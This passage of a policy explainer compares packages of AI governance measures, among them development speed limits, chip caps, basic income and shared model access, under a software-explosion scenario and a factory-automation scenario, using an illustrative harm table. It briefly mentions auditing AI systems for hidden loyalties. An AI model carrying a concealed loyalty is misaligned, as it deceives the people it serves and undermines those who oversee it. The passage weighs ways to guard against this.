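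A speed limit can also lower the leading country's own risk but raise the world's. In his study of agreements, Gan finds this for two rules, a monthly limit on risk and a requirement that researchers use older models. Both rules cause most of their delay late in the process, when AI is very powerful and a rival that keeps racing can catch up.

### Choosing three measures under two beliefs

Suppose a government with several leading AI companies can adopt only three of these measures.

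If a government thinks a software explosion is most likely, it could choose a speed limit enforced by resident inspectors, a cap on new chips, and law-following AI with audits for hidden loyalties. The chip cap reduces the danger of a sudden jump if the speed limit fails. Because the cap also protects the lead of current chip owners, the government needs the audits to make that lead harder to abuse. It would leave shared access for later, since more developers would make the speed limit harder to enforce. A matching limit abroad would help, because a cap in only one country shortens that country's lead.

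If the government instead expects software progress to stall and automated factories to replace workers over a decade or two, it could pay a basic income from a public fund, reserve some decisions for people, and share access to strong models. Citizens would depend on the payments, but human judges and soldiers could still refuse unjust orders, and courts could use their own AI to check the government's claims. A cap on chips would be less attractive because a country that adopted one alone could fall behind those that kept building.

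The government may be wrong about which future it faces. The points below are an invented measure of how much harm each set of measures prevents:

| Measures | If software explodes | If change comes through factories |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, chip cap, audits | 60 | 15 |
| Basic income, reserved decisions, shared access | 5 | 50 |

With these numbers, the speed limit and the measures that accompany it are the better choice if the chance of a software explosion is above about 39%. A government that accepted Forethought's rough estimate of 50% would therefore choose them.

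The speed limit also has to be in place before a software explosion begins, whereas the government could add a basic income during a slower change. This is a reason to choose the speed limit even if the odds of an explosion are somewhat lower. However, a public fund is most useful if it buys shares before AI companies become much more valuable, so waiting would make it less useful. If the government can't settle on a probability, it could start with the audits, which Hadshar and Davidson recommend whether there is one AI project or several.
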